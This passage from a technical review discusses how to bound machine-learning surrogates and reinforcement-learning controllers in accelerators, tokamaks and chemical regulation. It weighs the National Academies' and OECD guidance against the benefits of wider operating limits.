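The surrogate was a network trained on 63 days of archived data, and it predicted the timing signals very well on held-out data (R² = 0.99). Pretraining on it helped at 73 turns, but at 89 turns a pretrained agent learned more slowly and less steadily than the one that started untrained. (The paper's summary table lists the 89-turn agent as pretrained, but the text says the successful one started untrained.) Haj Tahar and colleagues attribute the slower, less steady learning to the difference between the archived conditions and the 89-turn configuration. This may not fully explain it, because the archive includes about three months of operation with what appear to be the same two resonators. The paper also describes only one run of each kind, and learning by trial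 and error varies from run to run.

In the last test, the agent controlled beams of up to 800 µA, 40 times the training current, without retraining. After a deliberate disturbance at 300 µA, it reduced losses from 95 to 0.3 nanoamperes in three steps. The agent triggered no interlocks, but above 300 µA the program that created the random disturbances triggered some before the agent could act. The team then narrowed the range of permitted settings and reduced the maximum step size. This resembles a trust region, except that the team chose the new limits itself rather than using a rule that compares predictions with results.

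The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) finds that existing accelerator deployments rely on penalties, resets and cautious clipping of commands, and that none offers a formal guarantee. It suggests, as one alternative, a control barrier function, which permits only actions that keep the machine in a safe set of states. But if the check depends on a surrogate model of the machine, it can approve an action that is unsafe on the real one.

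### A surrogate that only proposes

Another way to limit a model is to give it no direct control of the hardware. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) did this on TCV, a Swiss tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). Their surrogate replaces a solver that calculates the coil currents needed for a desired plasma shape. The surrogate sends these currents as targets to a conventional controller, which sets the voltages, stabilises the plasma's position and enforces the operating limits.

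In experiments, this arrangement shaped the plasma more accurately than the standard procedure, in which operators prepare the coil currents before each run. The researchers also tested ending a run early in response to a signal, which a fixed plan of coil currents would not allow.

The conventional controller protects the machine but does not correct the surrogate's errors. In these experiments, the system did not measure the plasma's shape and correct it directly, so if the surrogate outputs permissible currents for the wrong shape, the controller will produce them. The design therefore suits tasks in which a wrong result within the operating limits wastes an experiment but does not damage the device.

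### What official bodies ask for

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers systems such as self-driving cars, medical devices and robots that work near people. George Pappas, who chaired the study's committee, says in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems would like an error rate of one in a billion. An accuracy of 95% to 97% means an error rate of 3% to 5%, which is 30 to 50 million times as high.

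Testing alone cannot close this gap. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion trials in a row without an error. At one second per call, the surrogate from the cost example would take 95 years to run them, and computing the correct answers with the solver would take 1,000 times as long. Adding safeguards helps, but it would take eight that each catch 90% of the remaining errors to reduce an error rate of 5% to below one in a billion. They would also have to fail independently, and two checks that examine the same inputs usually do not.

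The committee therefore asks for changes in the whole system, including backup strategies and checks that detect when a mistake is likely. It also reports that methods for proving properties of neural networks work only on networks far smaller than those in use, and that engineers have few established ways to evaluate a model after it goes into operation. The National Academies present this as a research agenda, so it is not a standard for products to meet.

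Chemical regulation is more specific. The OECD lists five pieces of information that should accompany a model that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure:

- a defined endpoint, meaning the property that the model predicts
- an unambiguous algorithm
- "a defined domain of applicability"
- suitable measures of fit, robustness and predictive power
- an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

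A good model can still give a bad answer for a substance outside its domain, so the OECD (2023) added checklists for individual predictions. An assessor checks that the input was correct, the substance lies within the domain, and the prediction is reliable and suits the purpose. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* applies to any modelling technique, including neural networks, and adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

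The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says the framework reflects its ten years of practice in evaluating such predictions under EU chemicals law. It expects companies to explain how they reached a conclusion from several predictions. In its example, one of two predictions is unreliable and outside the domain, so only the other counts. A regulator can apply this rule easily because it has time to examine each substance, but a controller that acts every 10 seconds needs software to make the same decision.

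These requirements can conflict with the way learned controllers work. Under the National Academies' recommendation for the Department of Energy, the half-hour of retraining at Injector 2 would count as a change to the model and require requalification. If that took a week, the operators could no longer use frequent retraining to correct drift. They could keep the network fixed and accept gradually rising losses, or qualify the retraining procedure, with bounds on how much it may change the network. The second option is attractive but harder to test, because the tests must cover every network the procedure might produce.

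### How strict the limits should be

Pappas describes the disagreement as one between two engineering cultures. Safety engineers restrict the domain until the system is safe enough, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

One argument for wider limits is that strict ones can reject useful predictions. The models of surgical robots became more accurate just outside their training range, and more than half of the severe-accident predictions that LADDR rejected were good. Restricting the Injector 2 agent to its training current would have ruled out the successful test at 800 µA. The National Academies warn that a single model built to withstand every change may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly. They suggest combining several models or switching between them. Britton and colleagues note that hard limits can reject scientifically interesting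 borderline results.

Wide limits rely on untested extrapolation, and success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with another. The Injector 2 agent coped with 40 times the current, but moving from 73 to 74 turns required the longest retraining of the campaign and caused 51 interlocks. In a similar example from the National Academies, a learned drone-racing controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it after a small change to the track.

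Much of the dispute depends on how serious an error would be. In the earlier example, a fallback takes 1,000 seconds. If a bad answer wastes a day of laboratory work (86,400 seconds), the fallback is worth running whenever the chance of a bad answer exceeds 1,000/86,400, or about 1.2%. If a bad answer stops a machine for a month, the threshold is about 0.04%. If it wastes only ten minutes, the fallback is never worth running. This supports the advice of Britton and colleagues to use scores or staged review for exploratory work, and hard limits where an output affects a facility or cannot be undone.

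The calculation has two weaknesses. It requires the probability of a bad answer, which is least certain outside the tested range, where the dispute arises. It also assumes that the same people bear the delay and the repair bill. A research group that wants quick results bears the delay, while the facility pays for the repair, so the group will tend to prefer wider limits than the facility does.

Engineers can widen the limits in stages instead of settling them in advance. At Injector 2, the team tested the agent at beam currents of 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 800 µA, and allowed it smaller steps when the beam became more sensitive. Each successful stage provided some evidence for trying the next. The series took about an hour and a half in a single configuration, so it is weak evidence for long-term operation, even at 800 µA. It did not include the nominal current of 2,000 µA.
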